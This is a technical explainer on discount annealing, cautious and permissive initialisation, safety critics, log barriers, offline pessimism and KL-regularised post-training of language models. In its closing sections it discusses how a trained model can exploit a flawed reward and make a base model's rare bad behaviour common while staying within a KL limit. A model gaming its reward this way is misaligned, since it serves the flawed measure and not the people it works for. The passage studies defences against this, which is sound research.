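Discount annealing means raising γ towards 1 during training. The theorem compares only the exact solutions for different discount factors, so it does not guarantee that every intermediate estimate is cautious. If the table starts with a value of −1 for the stuck car, the car counts as a success until enough updates have corrected the value. This takes 4 sweeps at γ = 0.8, 69 at 0.99 and 6,932 at 0.9999.

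With a table, a cautious start avoids this problem. Suppose every entry starts at max{l, g}, the solution for γ = 0, so that only states already in the target set count as successes. If the state and action determine the next state, as in the setting of Hsu and colleagues, no update can push an entry below its true value. Each update moves an entry part of the way towards a value computed from estimates that are at least as high as the true values. That value is therefore at least as high as the entry's true value, and so is the updated entry.

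The estimates therefore stay conservative throughout training, whatever the schedule for γ, even if γ equals 1 from the start. On the line, each undiscounted sweep from this starting point adds one state, and the estimates reach the true values after three sweeps.

The argument fails for a network because its estimates for different states share parameters. Lowering the value of a state near the target can also lower the estimate for a state from which the vehicle will crash, pushing that estimate below the true value even if the network's initial estimates were cautious everywhere.

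### When the same schedule starts permissive

Fisac and colleagues published a discounted equation for safety alone in 2019, two years before the reach-avoid version. There is no target, and the agent only has to stay out of the failure region forever. Its value is the highest failure margin that it will ever encounter, and the discounted equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min_u V(s′) }.

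A state counts as safe if V(s) ≤ 0. The present margin g(s) is now never larger than the second term, so putting weight on g(s) lowers the value. A low discount factor therefore makes states look safer than they are.

Suppose a cart has a failure margin of −1 and will unavoidably fall off a ledge at the next step, after which the margin stays at 1. The cart's value is −(1 − γ) + γ = 2γ − 1. This is negative until γ reaches 0.5, so below that the cart counts as safe even though it is certain to fall. If the cart rolls towards the ledge through states with margins of −3, −2 and −1, the values are those in the line example with their signs reversed. The state with margin −3 counts as unsafe only once γ exceeds about 0.88, the state with margin −2 once it exceeds about 0.78, and the state with margin −1 once it exceeds 0.50. At γ = 0.75, the only warning comes one step before the fall.

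Annealing corrects the error in both problems. The solutions start cautious and relax in reach-avoid learning, but they start permissive and tighten in safety-only learning.

Researchers still use discounted safety values. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn one from recordings of extreme driving and use it as a cost when training a controller to swerve around obstacles (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*).

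### Does caution or contraction do the work?

Researchers also use annealing for safety-only learning, where it starts permissive, so a cautious start is probably not the reason that annealing helps. In both problems, the contraction is strong early in training, when γ is low. Errors in the initial guess then disappear quickly, and later stages start from roughly correct estimates.

Hsu and colleagues' experience fits this explanation. To show the growing sets, they trained on a simulated particle that moves upwards at a constant speed and can only steer sideways around obstacles. They started γ at 0.8 and halved its distance from 1 after each twentieth of training, capping it at 0.999999. They report that starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that the network could not learn the value function well, but they give no figures for comparison.

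Another of their experiments suggests that annealing isn't always necessary. For the same kind of particle, they kept γ at 0.9999 throughout 400,000 training updates. Averaged over 50 runs, the reach-avoid method eventually succeeded more often than ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-chosen penalty for failure, so the reach-avoid score itself was evidently useful there.

Without a discount, updates can also stay conservative even though they are no longer a contraction. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) study safety-only problems on a grid with known dynamics, aiming to reuse an old solution after something changes, such as a drone's mass. They prove that undiscounted updates converge to the true values if the starting values are at least as optimistic as the true ones. From other starting values, the result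 is still conservative but may never reach the true solution.

In safety learning, then, the permissive start leads to the exact answer and the cautious start can get stuck, which is the reverse of reach-avoid learning. Undiscounted safety updates can detect a danger but may be unable to clear a false alarm, while undiscounted reach-avoid updates can find a route to the target but may be unable to remove a false success, as with the stuck car. Starting from the present margins is enough in both problems, though that start is permissive for safety and cautious for reach-avoid.

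Contraction makes the starting point irrelevant in the long run, but the computation takes longer. Herbert and colleagues found their method 1.6 times as fast as the standard undiscounted method and 6.2 times as fast as a discounted one in their examples, which included a drone model with ten state variables. They had not tuned the discount factor, so the second figure probably overstates the difference.

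### What neural networks did to the guarantee

Hsu and colleagues used a table of 81 by 241 cells for the particle and found that the discounted sets stayed inside the true set, as the theorem predicts. They then used double DQN, which chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another. Its sets were also mostly too small, with some errors near the boundary.

Harder tasks produced many more errors. The Dubins car drives at a constant speed and can go straight or turn at a fixed rate in either direction. It has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. Lunar Lander is a standard simulated landing task, adapted here so that the craft must reach a rectangular region. In the pursuit game, one car tries to reach the inner circle before another catches it.

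A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the learned policy fails. A false failure is the reverse.

| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, sharper turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, wider turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The theorem rules out false successes for the exact solution, yet the false-success rate is the higher of the two in every row. One likely reason is that taking the minimum over actions tends to select estimates that are too low, and low values mean success here. This is the reverse of DQN's overestimation, which double DQN reduces but doesn't remove.

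The rates also include mistakes by the policy. A state may belong to the true reach-avoid set because perfect steering would succeed from there, even though the learned policy steers badly and crashes. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns what the best control could achieve, while whether to trust the trained vehicle depends on what its own policy will do.

The results can't show whether annealing γ made the errors less frequent. Hsu and colleagues seem to have trained the Dubins car with γ fixed at 0.9999 and the network initialised to the cautious values max{l, g}. They seem to have annealed γ only for the lander and the game. Those two tasks had the highest false-success rates, but they are also the hardest. The lander's network apparently started from g, under which every state outside the failure region counts as a success. Even with a low initial γ, the network's values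 are not cautious until training has corrected them.

### Simulating the policy before trusting it

Hsu and colleagues recommend treating the network's output as untrusted. To decide whether a state is safe, they simulate the learned policy from that state instead of relying on the predicted value. The state counts as a success if the simulated car reaches the inner circle without leaving the outer one.

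This brings the car's false-success rate to zero by definition, because a simulated success demonstrates that the policy works in the simulator. The two cars still have false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%, presumably from states where better steering would have succeeded.

The same check can protect a vehicle that normally follows some other policy:

1. Start in a state from which the learned reach-avoid policy succeeds in simulation.
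2. Before carrying out an action from the other policy, simulate that action followed by the reach-avoid policy.
3. If the simulation succeeds, allow the action. Otherwise use the reach-avoid policy, which the previous simulation has already shown to work.

The vehicle always has a tested way to finish the task, however inaccurate the network's values are. A poor network makes the safety check intervene more often but does not cause it to allow a crash.

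This depends on a simulator that starts from the correct state, reproduces the vehicle's motion accurately or with an error small enough to allow for, and runs fast enough to use while the vehicle is moving. With the settings in the paper, the car with sharper turns has a turning radius of 0.60, and the other has a radius of 0.75. If worn tyres turned the first car into the second and nobody updated the simulator, it could predict that a turn would stay inside the circle when the real car would leave it.

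An opponent creates a further problem, because the simulation has to assume how the opponent will behave, and success against one opponent doesn't guarantee success against a better one. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues first simulated both cars with their learned policies. They then replaced the pursuer's policy with every sequence of ten actions from a choice of three (59,049 sequences), with each action lasting five time steps. In a sample of starting states where the first simulation had predicted success, the prediction was wrong in 33% of cases. In some games the pursuer won by first making moves that looked pointless but led to states that had been rare in the network's training.

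### Removing annealing and certifying whole regions

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids annealing by multiplying every margin t steps ahead by γᵗ before comparing it with the others. It reverses the signs, so that r(s) > 0 inside the target, c(s) > 0 where the constraints hold, and positive values mean success. Because γᵗ is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the exact value is positive precisely in the reach-avoid set, whatever γ is.

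Without disturbances, the equation is

V(s) = min{ c(s), max{ r(s), γ max_u V(s′) } }.

It contracts by a factor of γ. On the line of four states, r is 1, −1, −2 and −3, and the values are 1, γ, γ² and γ³. All four states are in the set even at γ = 0.1, where the earlier method finds only state 0. Li and colleagues argue that this reduces computation by a factor of N if annealing would otherwise require solving N equations in sequence. The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because each stage of annealing starts from the previous solution.

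The sign is exact, but it is hard to determine for distant states because their values are close to 0. At γ = 0.95, a state 100 steps from the target has a value of about 0.006. The stuck car never reaches the target and never fails, so its value is exactly 0 at any γ. A network that overestimates by 0.01 would count the stuck car as a success, and one that underestimates by the same amount would reject the distant state.

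A higher discount factor γ separates the two cases better but makes the value function harder to learn. Li and colleagues prove that the value changes at a limited rate between neighbouring states if γ is less than 1/L. Here L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, so L = 1.01 requires γ below about 0.990. With a larger γ, the value can jump at the edge of the set, which they found could destabilise training. A very small γ tended to give a set that was too small. They chose 0.95 for both main tasks.

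The first task is a drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone has to overtake another on the way through a gate. The second is overtaking on a highway with oncoming traffic. From random starting states inside the learned set, the policy succeeded in 88.9% of drone races and 99.2% of highway simulations. About one in nine predicted successes in the drone race therefore failed, even though the sign of the value function is exact in theory. These tests also used random disturbances instead of worst-case ones.

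Li and colleagues check whole regions of starting states after training to obtain a guarantee. Their faster method simulates the learned policy once without disturbances and records its actions. It then bounds how far the vehicle could drift from that path if it started nearby, took the same actions and met the worst permitted disturbances. If the margins along the path are large enough to absorb this drift, every starting state in the region is safe.

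The bound grows quickly. If each step can multiply an existing deviation by up to 1.1 and disturbances can add 0.01, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 becomes 0.74 after 15 steps and 3.4 after 30. The second method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the worst margins over a set that encloses the possible paths more tightly. It certifies more states but takes longer. Both methods could run about ten times a second in the two tasks.

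In simulation, every test that started in a region certified by the second method succeeded. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states, and the overtaking drone succeeded from all of them, not counting a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or failures of the tracking system. The certificate accounts for unexpected acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s² by the other drone, but not for a flat battery.

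The certificate doesn't require the network to have converged or its policy to be optimal. A bad policy only reduces the number of states that pass. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, divide the work in a similar way. They prove that exact policy iteration for reach-avoid problems with disturbances improves steadily towards the largest possible set. In their practical method, neural networks replace the exact steps and propose a path, which the method verifies against the worst disturbances before the system acts.

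### Separating contraction from accuracy

In the discounted safety equation, lowering γ strengthens the contraction but makes the solution less accurate. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters to control these two effects. Its method evaluates how safe a given policy is, but does not learn a policy.

From each recorded state, the method looks ahead a random number of steps, n, and takes the highest failure margin along the way. After each step the lookahead continues with probability λ, so at λ = 0.99 it averages 100 steps. With probability δⁿ, the method then compares this margin with the current estimate at the final state; otherwise it ignores the estimate.

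Old errors can enter each update only through that estimate, so the update multiplies them by at most the average of δⁿ, which is (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). When λ and δ are both 0.99, this factor is about 0.50, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes 7 sweeps, compared with 459 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed below 1.

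Until then, the solution is at or below the true value, so it is permissive. Suppose a robot's failure margin is −1 until it falls and 1 afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the exact one-step solution predicts the fall at most 68 steps ahead. With λ and δ at 0.99 and no cap on the lookahead, the new method predicts it up to 166 steps ahead. Doomed states earlier than that still count as safe.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to balance on flat ground, on rough ground, and while balls flew at it. The annealed baseline used the one-step safety equation and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives the percentage of doomed states that each method counted as safe.

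| Method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Flying balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-reachability, λ = 0.99 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| λ-reachability, λ = 0 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| Annealed baseline | 49.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Supervised learning from complete trajectories | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The difference is very large, but the second row suggests that most of it comes from the long lookahead and little from annealing. At λ = 0, the method looks only one step ahead, and its equation becomes the discounted safety equation with δ in place of γ. This version uses no annealing, yet it does about as badly as the annealed baseline.

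The short training run also favoured a long lookahead. Training in simulation lasted 2,000 gradient steps, and the target network moved 5% of the way towards the trained one every ten steps, which amounts to about ten complete replacements. One-step updates could therefore carry information about a fall only about ten steps back in time, except where the network generalised further. A longer run, or a final γ closer to 1, might have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues also list only one training seed, and their method averages two networks while the baseline uses one.

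The two parameters are fully separate only in the limit. On flat ground with λ = 0.99, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of doomed states that counted as safe from 0.2% to 17.5%.

The advantage was smaller on a real robot. On flat ground, the method classified 20.3% of doomed states as safe, compared with 45.2% for the baseline. With flying balls, the rates were 30.5% and 72.2%. For these tests, the method was also trained with loss terms that the baseline lacked, including one for the sign of the value, so lookahead may not explain the whole difference. On flat ground, an average lookahead of two steps did slightly better than one of 100, with 18.8% of doomed states classified as safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions less reliable.

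## Does starting cautious and relaxing later help in other kinds of training?

Starting cautiously can reduce failures and speed up learning even when the proof no longer applies because training uses a neural network. The caution then acts as an inductive bias, a preference built into training that influences which policy it finds but does not guarantee anything about that policy. Whether this helps depends on what the caution restricts, and for some problems it is better to start relaxed and become more cautious later.

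A cautious start could help for three reasons. It changes which data the agent gathers. For example, a robot that rarely falls spends more time walking. It can make the early learning problem easier, as a low discount factor does in reach-avoid learning. It can also limit how far each update moves the policy, so data gathered before the update remain relevant. But an agent that avoids part of its environment can't learn whether anything good is there.

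### Safety critics that overestimate risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained simulated robots with a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure such as a fall. The critic learns by bootstrapping from a signal that indicates only whether a failure has occurred. An extra term in its loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so the critic tends to overestimate the risk of new behaviour.

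The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − F),

where χ is the failure rate per episode that the designer allows, and F is the rate in the previous round of training. F starts equal to χ, so the threshold starts at zero and rises only once the agent fails less often than allowed. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, a failure rate of 1% raises it to 0.0002. In the practical version, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. On this description, the threshold makes no difference to the action, although χ still affects the policy update.

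The main theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ A/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's average risk advantage, δ limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and A is the largest average risk advantage in any state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and the only bound they can give on A in advance is 2. With A = 2, the last term is 2,800, although the whole expression is meant to bound a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by more than 28 to cancel that term, but they cap its estimates at 1. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

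The experiments gave more encouraging results on five tasks: steering a point and a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm under two constraints, and walking with a four-legged robot. With four random seeds per task, the method had failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier safe-exploration methods, and its rewards were similar or better. Two of those earlier methods also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training, so caution made the most difference while the agent was gathering its first data.

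A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even at χ = 0 there were quite a few failures, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's early errors. The critic has to be trained on some failures before it can predict them, so it offers the least protection at the start.

They also tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the term that causes the overestimation and found nearly the same performance. In the theorem, this overestimation provides the safety margin. Since a hundredfold change in the weight made so little difference, most of the benefit may come from having a safety critic at all and choosing the least risky of 100 actions.

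### Starting strictly inside the constraints

A log-barrier method starts from a policy that already satisfies every constraint and makes it increasingly costly to approach the limits. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraints as fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x contains the parameters, and minimise

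f₀(x) − η Σ log(−fᵢ(x)),

where f₀ is the loss, such as the negative of the expected return. The second part grows to infinity as any constraint approaches its limit.

Suppose a machine should run as fast as possible at a speed x below 1. Then f₀ = −x, and the minimum is at x = 1 − η. With η = 0.1 the machine runs at 0.9, and with η = 0.01 it runs at 0.99. Lowering η relaxes the caution, and the speed approaches its limit from below. An ordinary gradient step could still overshoot, so the method limits each step to at most half the remaining margin. From a speed of 0.8, the next speed can be at most 0.9 and the one after that at most 0.95.

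Usmanova and colleagues prove that every policy their algorithm tries during training satisfies the constraints with high probability. To choose its steps, the algorithm needs a known safe starting point, a bound on how sharply each function curves, and bounds on the measurement noise. There must also be a direction that leads away from all nearby constraint limits at once. If the functions are not convex, as with a neural network, the proof guarantees only an approximate stationary point of the constrained problem, which may be far from optimal.

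Staying safe also takes a lot of data, because small measurement errors matter more near a limit. In the non-convex case, reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁷ measurements, so a tenfold improvement takes 10 million times as many. If the algorithm has to estimate gradients from measured returns alone, the bound also includes a factor of the number of parameters squared, which is 100 million for a network with 10,000 weights.

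The guarantee survives function approximation if the bounds on curvature and noise are correct. For a network controlling a real machine, nobody knows these bounds exactly. If they are too low, a step can cross a limit, and if they are too high, learning is slower than necessary. Usmanova and colleagues report that the method was effective at minimising violations in a high-dimensional reinforcement learning task, which is a weaker claim than saying there were none.

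A safe start can also confine learning to a poor region. Suppose a walking robot is stable at speeds below 1 metre per second and above 2, but falls at speeds in between. The method keeps each entire step inside the constraints, so a robot that starts at 0.5 will never reach 3, however small η becomes.

The caution doesn't always relax, either. The algorithm lowers η during training in the strongly convex case, where the loss curves upwards at a fixed rate or faster. For other problems, the basic algorithm keeps η fixed, and the policy moves closer to the limits only because training starts well away from them.

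### Pessimism before going online

Agents can also learn from recorded data before they act. Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they lower the estimated value of actions that rarely or never appear in the data. This discourages the agent from choosing an action just because its value is overestimated.

Jin, Yang and Wang proved in 2021 that pessimism reduces how much the data must cover in linear MDPs, which include tabular ones. Their method subtracts from every estimate a penalty at least as large as the likely error. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most twice the total penalty along an optimal policy's path, so the data need to cover only what an optimal policy would do. The proof relies on the penalties exceeding the errors, and no one knows how to compute such penalties reliably for a deep network.

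Pessimism can become a problem when the agent starts to act online. Suppose pessimistic training gives the factory operator the optimal policy but undervalues it, so that repairing a worn machine appears to be worth 4 instead of 6.21, and running it appears to be worth 3. The operator then tries running a worn machine and finds that running it repeatedly yields 5. Because this is more than the 4 estimated for repairing, the operator stops repairing, and the policy gets worse. The policy recovers only after the operator has tried repairs often enough to correct the estimate of their value.

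Nakamoto and colleagues described this kind of early decline in 2023. Their remedy, Cal-QL, keeps pessimistic estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If that policy was optimal in the example, the estimate for repairs stays near 6.21 and running never looks better than repairing. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

Other results suggest that pessimism may be unnecessary once the agent can gather its own data. In the same year, Ball and colleagues trained agents online from scratch, drawing half of each batch from recorded data and half from new experience. They limited overestimation with layer normalisation instead of an explicit penalty. Their method matched existing ones or outperformed them by a factor of up to 2.5. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues kept the pretrained networks but discarded the recorded data.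 They first collected a small amount of experience with the pretrained policy, then continued training with a non-pessimistic method. The recorded data and the pretrained policy seem to account for much of the benefit, and continued pessimism can hinder further training.

### Raising the discount factor for rewards

In ordinary reward learning, a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted, which is not the same as cautious. If a schedule started the discount factor at 0.5, the factory operator would first learn never to repair the machine.

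Starting with a lower γ may still make learning easier. The optimal policy for the machine is the same at γ = 0.7 as at 0.9, but at 0.7 the error shrinks a hundredfold in 13 sweeps instead of 44. With a table, the starting point doesn't affect the limit, so training can begin at 0.7 and finish at 0.9 without losing the convergence guarantee.

Approximation gives a further reason to use a lower discount factor, as Petrik and Scherrer pointed out in 2008. Suppose the goal is to maximise the return at γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, but training uses a lower value γ′. The two returns of any policy differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′), so an optimal policy for γ′ loses at most that much at γ. To this we can add the error bound for approximate policy iteration, with ε = 0.01:

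| Discount factor in training | Loss from short-sightedness | Loss from approximation | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

No return can exceed 100, so we learn little about the policy from even the best of these bounds. But the table shows how training with γ below its final value can give a better guarantee than training with the final value. Raising γ to that value brings back the larger approximation term.

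François-Lavet and colleagues tested this with DQN in 2015. Raising γ gradually to its final value significantly reduced the number of learning steps. When they also changed the learning rate during training, the method outperformed the original DQN in several experiments. They linked the gain to the instability of neural networks in value iteration, and warned that learning could also get stuck in a local optimum. In 2018, OpenAI used a similar schedule to train agents for the video game Dota 2, raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. With this change, a future reward lost half its weight over about five minutes instead of 46 seconds.

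### Reference policies for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a pretrained base model. Many developers add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is often the base model itself, and maximise

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the reference. A small η means a strong penalty. The penalty limits both how far updates move the model and which responses it generates for further training.

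In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask whether such training makes good use of what the base model can already do. They treat a whole response as one action, so the problem has no later states. They measure a model's response coverage by C, the expected number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this number is one divided by the probability of an optimal response. A smaller C is better.

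Suppose the best response to some prompt has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, which makes C about 6. A second response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%. The remaining 33% is spread over thousands of useless responses with a reward of 0. If we draw 25 responses and keep the one with the highest reward, we get the best response more than 99% of the time.

Training the model is much slower. With a separate softmax parameter for each response, gradient ascent changes each parameter in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward of 0.62. This product is 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the second, so the second gains probability faster and leaves less for the best one. After roughly 10,000 exact updates with a step size of 0.2, the best response's probability has fallen to 0.36%, although the average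 reward has risen to 0.90. By then the useless responses have almost disappeared and the best one starts to recover, but slowly, because its low probability makes its gradient tiny.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be much worse. For any accuracy ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and an initial C of at most 6. The number of updates needed to reach and maintain that accuracy grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens even with a separate parameter for every response and exact gradients, so neither function approximation nor sampling noise causes it. It also happens with a penalty of any strength for departing from the base model.

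The example above shows why that penalty helps so little. For the best response to end up with a probability of 95%, η must be about 40, which makes the penalty so weak that it has little effect until the model has moved a long way. Even when the best response's probability has fallen to 0.36%, the penalty only about doubles its effective lead over the second, from 0.10 to 0.21.

### Resetting the reference

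The remedy in this theory is an approximate form of policy mirror descent. It keeps the penalty strong, but at the start of each round it resets the reference to the current policy. It then trains until the policy is close to the best one for that reference.

If each round finds the exact solution, the policy after t rounds gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(tηr), where r is its reward. The probability of an optimal response then never falls, and the gap from the highest reward is at most log C/(ηt). For the example, the three options compare as follows:

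| Training | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Falls to 0.36%, then reaches 50% after about 26,000 updates |
| η = 1, fixed reference, solved exactly | 23% |
| η = 1, reference reset after each exact solution | Rises every round and passes 50% in the eleventh |

Solving a round can take many updates, so a round is not comparable to an update. But the strong penalty makes the smaller problem in each round easier, and the resets let the policy keep improving.

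Approximate solutions are enough if they are very accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap after T rounds is at most log(2C)/(ηT), provided that in every round the KL divergence from the exact solution is at most

1/(64 C T² log(eT)).

With C = 6 and η = 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 249 rounds, and the divergence in each round must stay below about 6 billionths. For at least 80% of prompts, the model then always stays at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response. The theorem applies to any kind of policy, but it doesn't show that a training method can reach this accuracy.

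The analysis assumes a softmax policy that is linear in fixed features, with rewards also linear in them. For a version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of updates is on the order of CB³/ε³, where B bounds the size of the features times the size of the reward's weights. With C = 6, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 6 million updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of responses is larger by a factor of the number of features, so 1,000 features require about 6 billion responses. This is far better than exponential growth, but it is not a practical prediction, and it excludes the feature learning that ordinary fine-tuning allows.

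The experiment uses a modified version of the constructed problem, again with exact gradients. The method with resets, which moved the reference every 100 updates, improved steadily, while the method with a fixed reference hit a long plateau. This confirms the mechanism in a setting designed to produce it, but doesn't show whether coverage collapse is common in real language-model training.

DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's ProRL periodically reset the reference policy during training. ProRL reports that a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 fit the logarithm of the ratio between the new and current policies to the reward minus a baseline, which moves the reference automatically. Huang and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified version of this method under the same linear assumptions. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero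 trained successfully without a penalty towards a reference, so the penalty isn't always necessary, but these results don't show whether resets would have made training faster.

The theory also suggests that the one to four gradient steps commonly taken per batch may be too few to solve each round accurately. Clipping is secondary in the theory. With rewards between −1 and 1 and η = 1, the probability ratio for a whole response is clipped only when it falls outside 0.14 to 7.4. This range should be narrower when the penalty is stronger.

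### Is staying close to a trusted model safe?

Resets preserve useful responses, but they also weaken any protection that the original reference provided. With exact solutions, 249 rounds at η = 1 produce the same policy as solving a single problem with a penalty 249 times weaker, so the model takes a more cautious path but ends up just as far from the base model. If the reward is flawed, the resets help the model find responses that exploit the flaw.

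Keeping the reference fixed may not ensure safe behaviour either. Suppose the base model behaves badly in one conversation in a million. A policy that always behaves as the base model does in those conversations has a KL divergence from the base model of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Over a 1,000-token conversation, that is only about 0.014 per token. A limit on KL divergence therefore does not rule out a policy that makes the base model's extremely rare behaviour common.

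Cohen, Hutter and colleagues made a more general argument in 2024. A base model only predicts what trusted people would do. Because their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is uncertain, a good predictor gives some probability to simple behaviours that none of them would choose. If one of these behaviours earns more reward, an agent can adopt it with only a small increase in KL divergence from the base model. They proved a version of this result for idealised Bayesian predictors. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They proposed restricting the agent to actions that the trusted people might well take, instead of penalising departures from an average prediction.

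Work by Laidlaw and colleagues from the same year partly answers this. They proved that staying close to a reference policy can prevent an agent from exploiting a flawed reward, if that reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy. However, they recommended a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence between the states and actions that the two policies produce. In the example of one bad conversation in a million, the χ² divergence is about 1 million instead of 13.8, so the same behaviour is penalised much more heavily. In their experiments, which included language-model training, this measure prevented exploitation better than the usual penalty. But it helps much less if the predictor assigns the bad behaviour a fairly high probability, as Cohen and colleagues expect in unfamiliar situations.

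### When a permissive start works better

Many reinforcement learning methods are least cautious at the start and become more cautious later. The original DQN chose all its actions at random at first, then reduced the random share to 10% over the first million frames. Theoretical methods for online learning often go further and start with value estimates that are deliberately too high.

In the factory machine example, an optimistic start gathers better data. Suppose an operator starts with a table of zeros and always takes the action that looks best. If the operator happens to run a worn machine before trying a repair, running gets a positive estimate while repairing stays at zero, so the operator never repairs the machine. If every entry instead starts at 10, the highest possible return, running a worn machine lowers the estimate for running, so the operator tries a repair next.

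Risk-averse training can have a similar problem. Suppose a robot's objective is its average return in the worst 5% of episodes, and it fails to reach its goal in 90% of episodes, with the same return for every failure. The worst 5% are then all failures, so small improvements in the success rate don't change the objective, and the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues proved in 2022 that training can get stuck this way when it focuses on the worst episodes. Their method starts by optimising the average over all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while sampling difficult conditions more often. It worked in some cases where standard risk-averse training failed completely.

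Even the theory of conservative safety critics includes a schedule that tightens. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that if the allowed failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow only with the square root of the amount of data, provided that the critic's overestimates are large enough. A rate of exactly 1/√t allows about 2,000 failures in a million episodes, whereas a constant 3% allows 30,000. The schedule permits the most risk at the beginning, when the allowed rate is 100%. This makes sense in a simulator, but not for a robot whose owner can't afford to replace it.

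### Comparing schedules on the same network

To find out whether relaxing caution helps, researchers would have to compare training the same network with caution that relaxes, with constant caution, and with no caution, using the same data, amount of training and final objective. Such comparisons seem to be rare, and most of the available evidence covers only part of the question.

The safety-critic experiments compare strict and loose limits on failures, but they don't compare either with a limit that starts strict and then loosens. The DQN experiments compare a rising discount factor with the original algorithm. The offline-to-online methods differ in network design and use of data as well as in pessimism. The comparison for reference resets changes both the strength of the penalty and the policy it refers to, and uses no neural network.

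A test in language models would need to compare training with a strong penalty and a fixed reference, the same penalty and a periodically reset reference, and no penalty. It would also need to measure how often each model still produces correct responses that were rare in the base model, because average reward can rise while these responses disappear.
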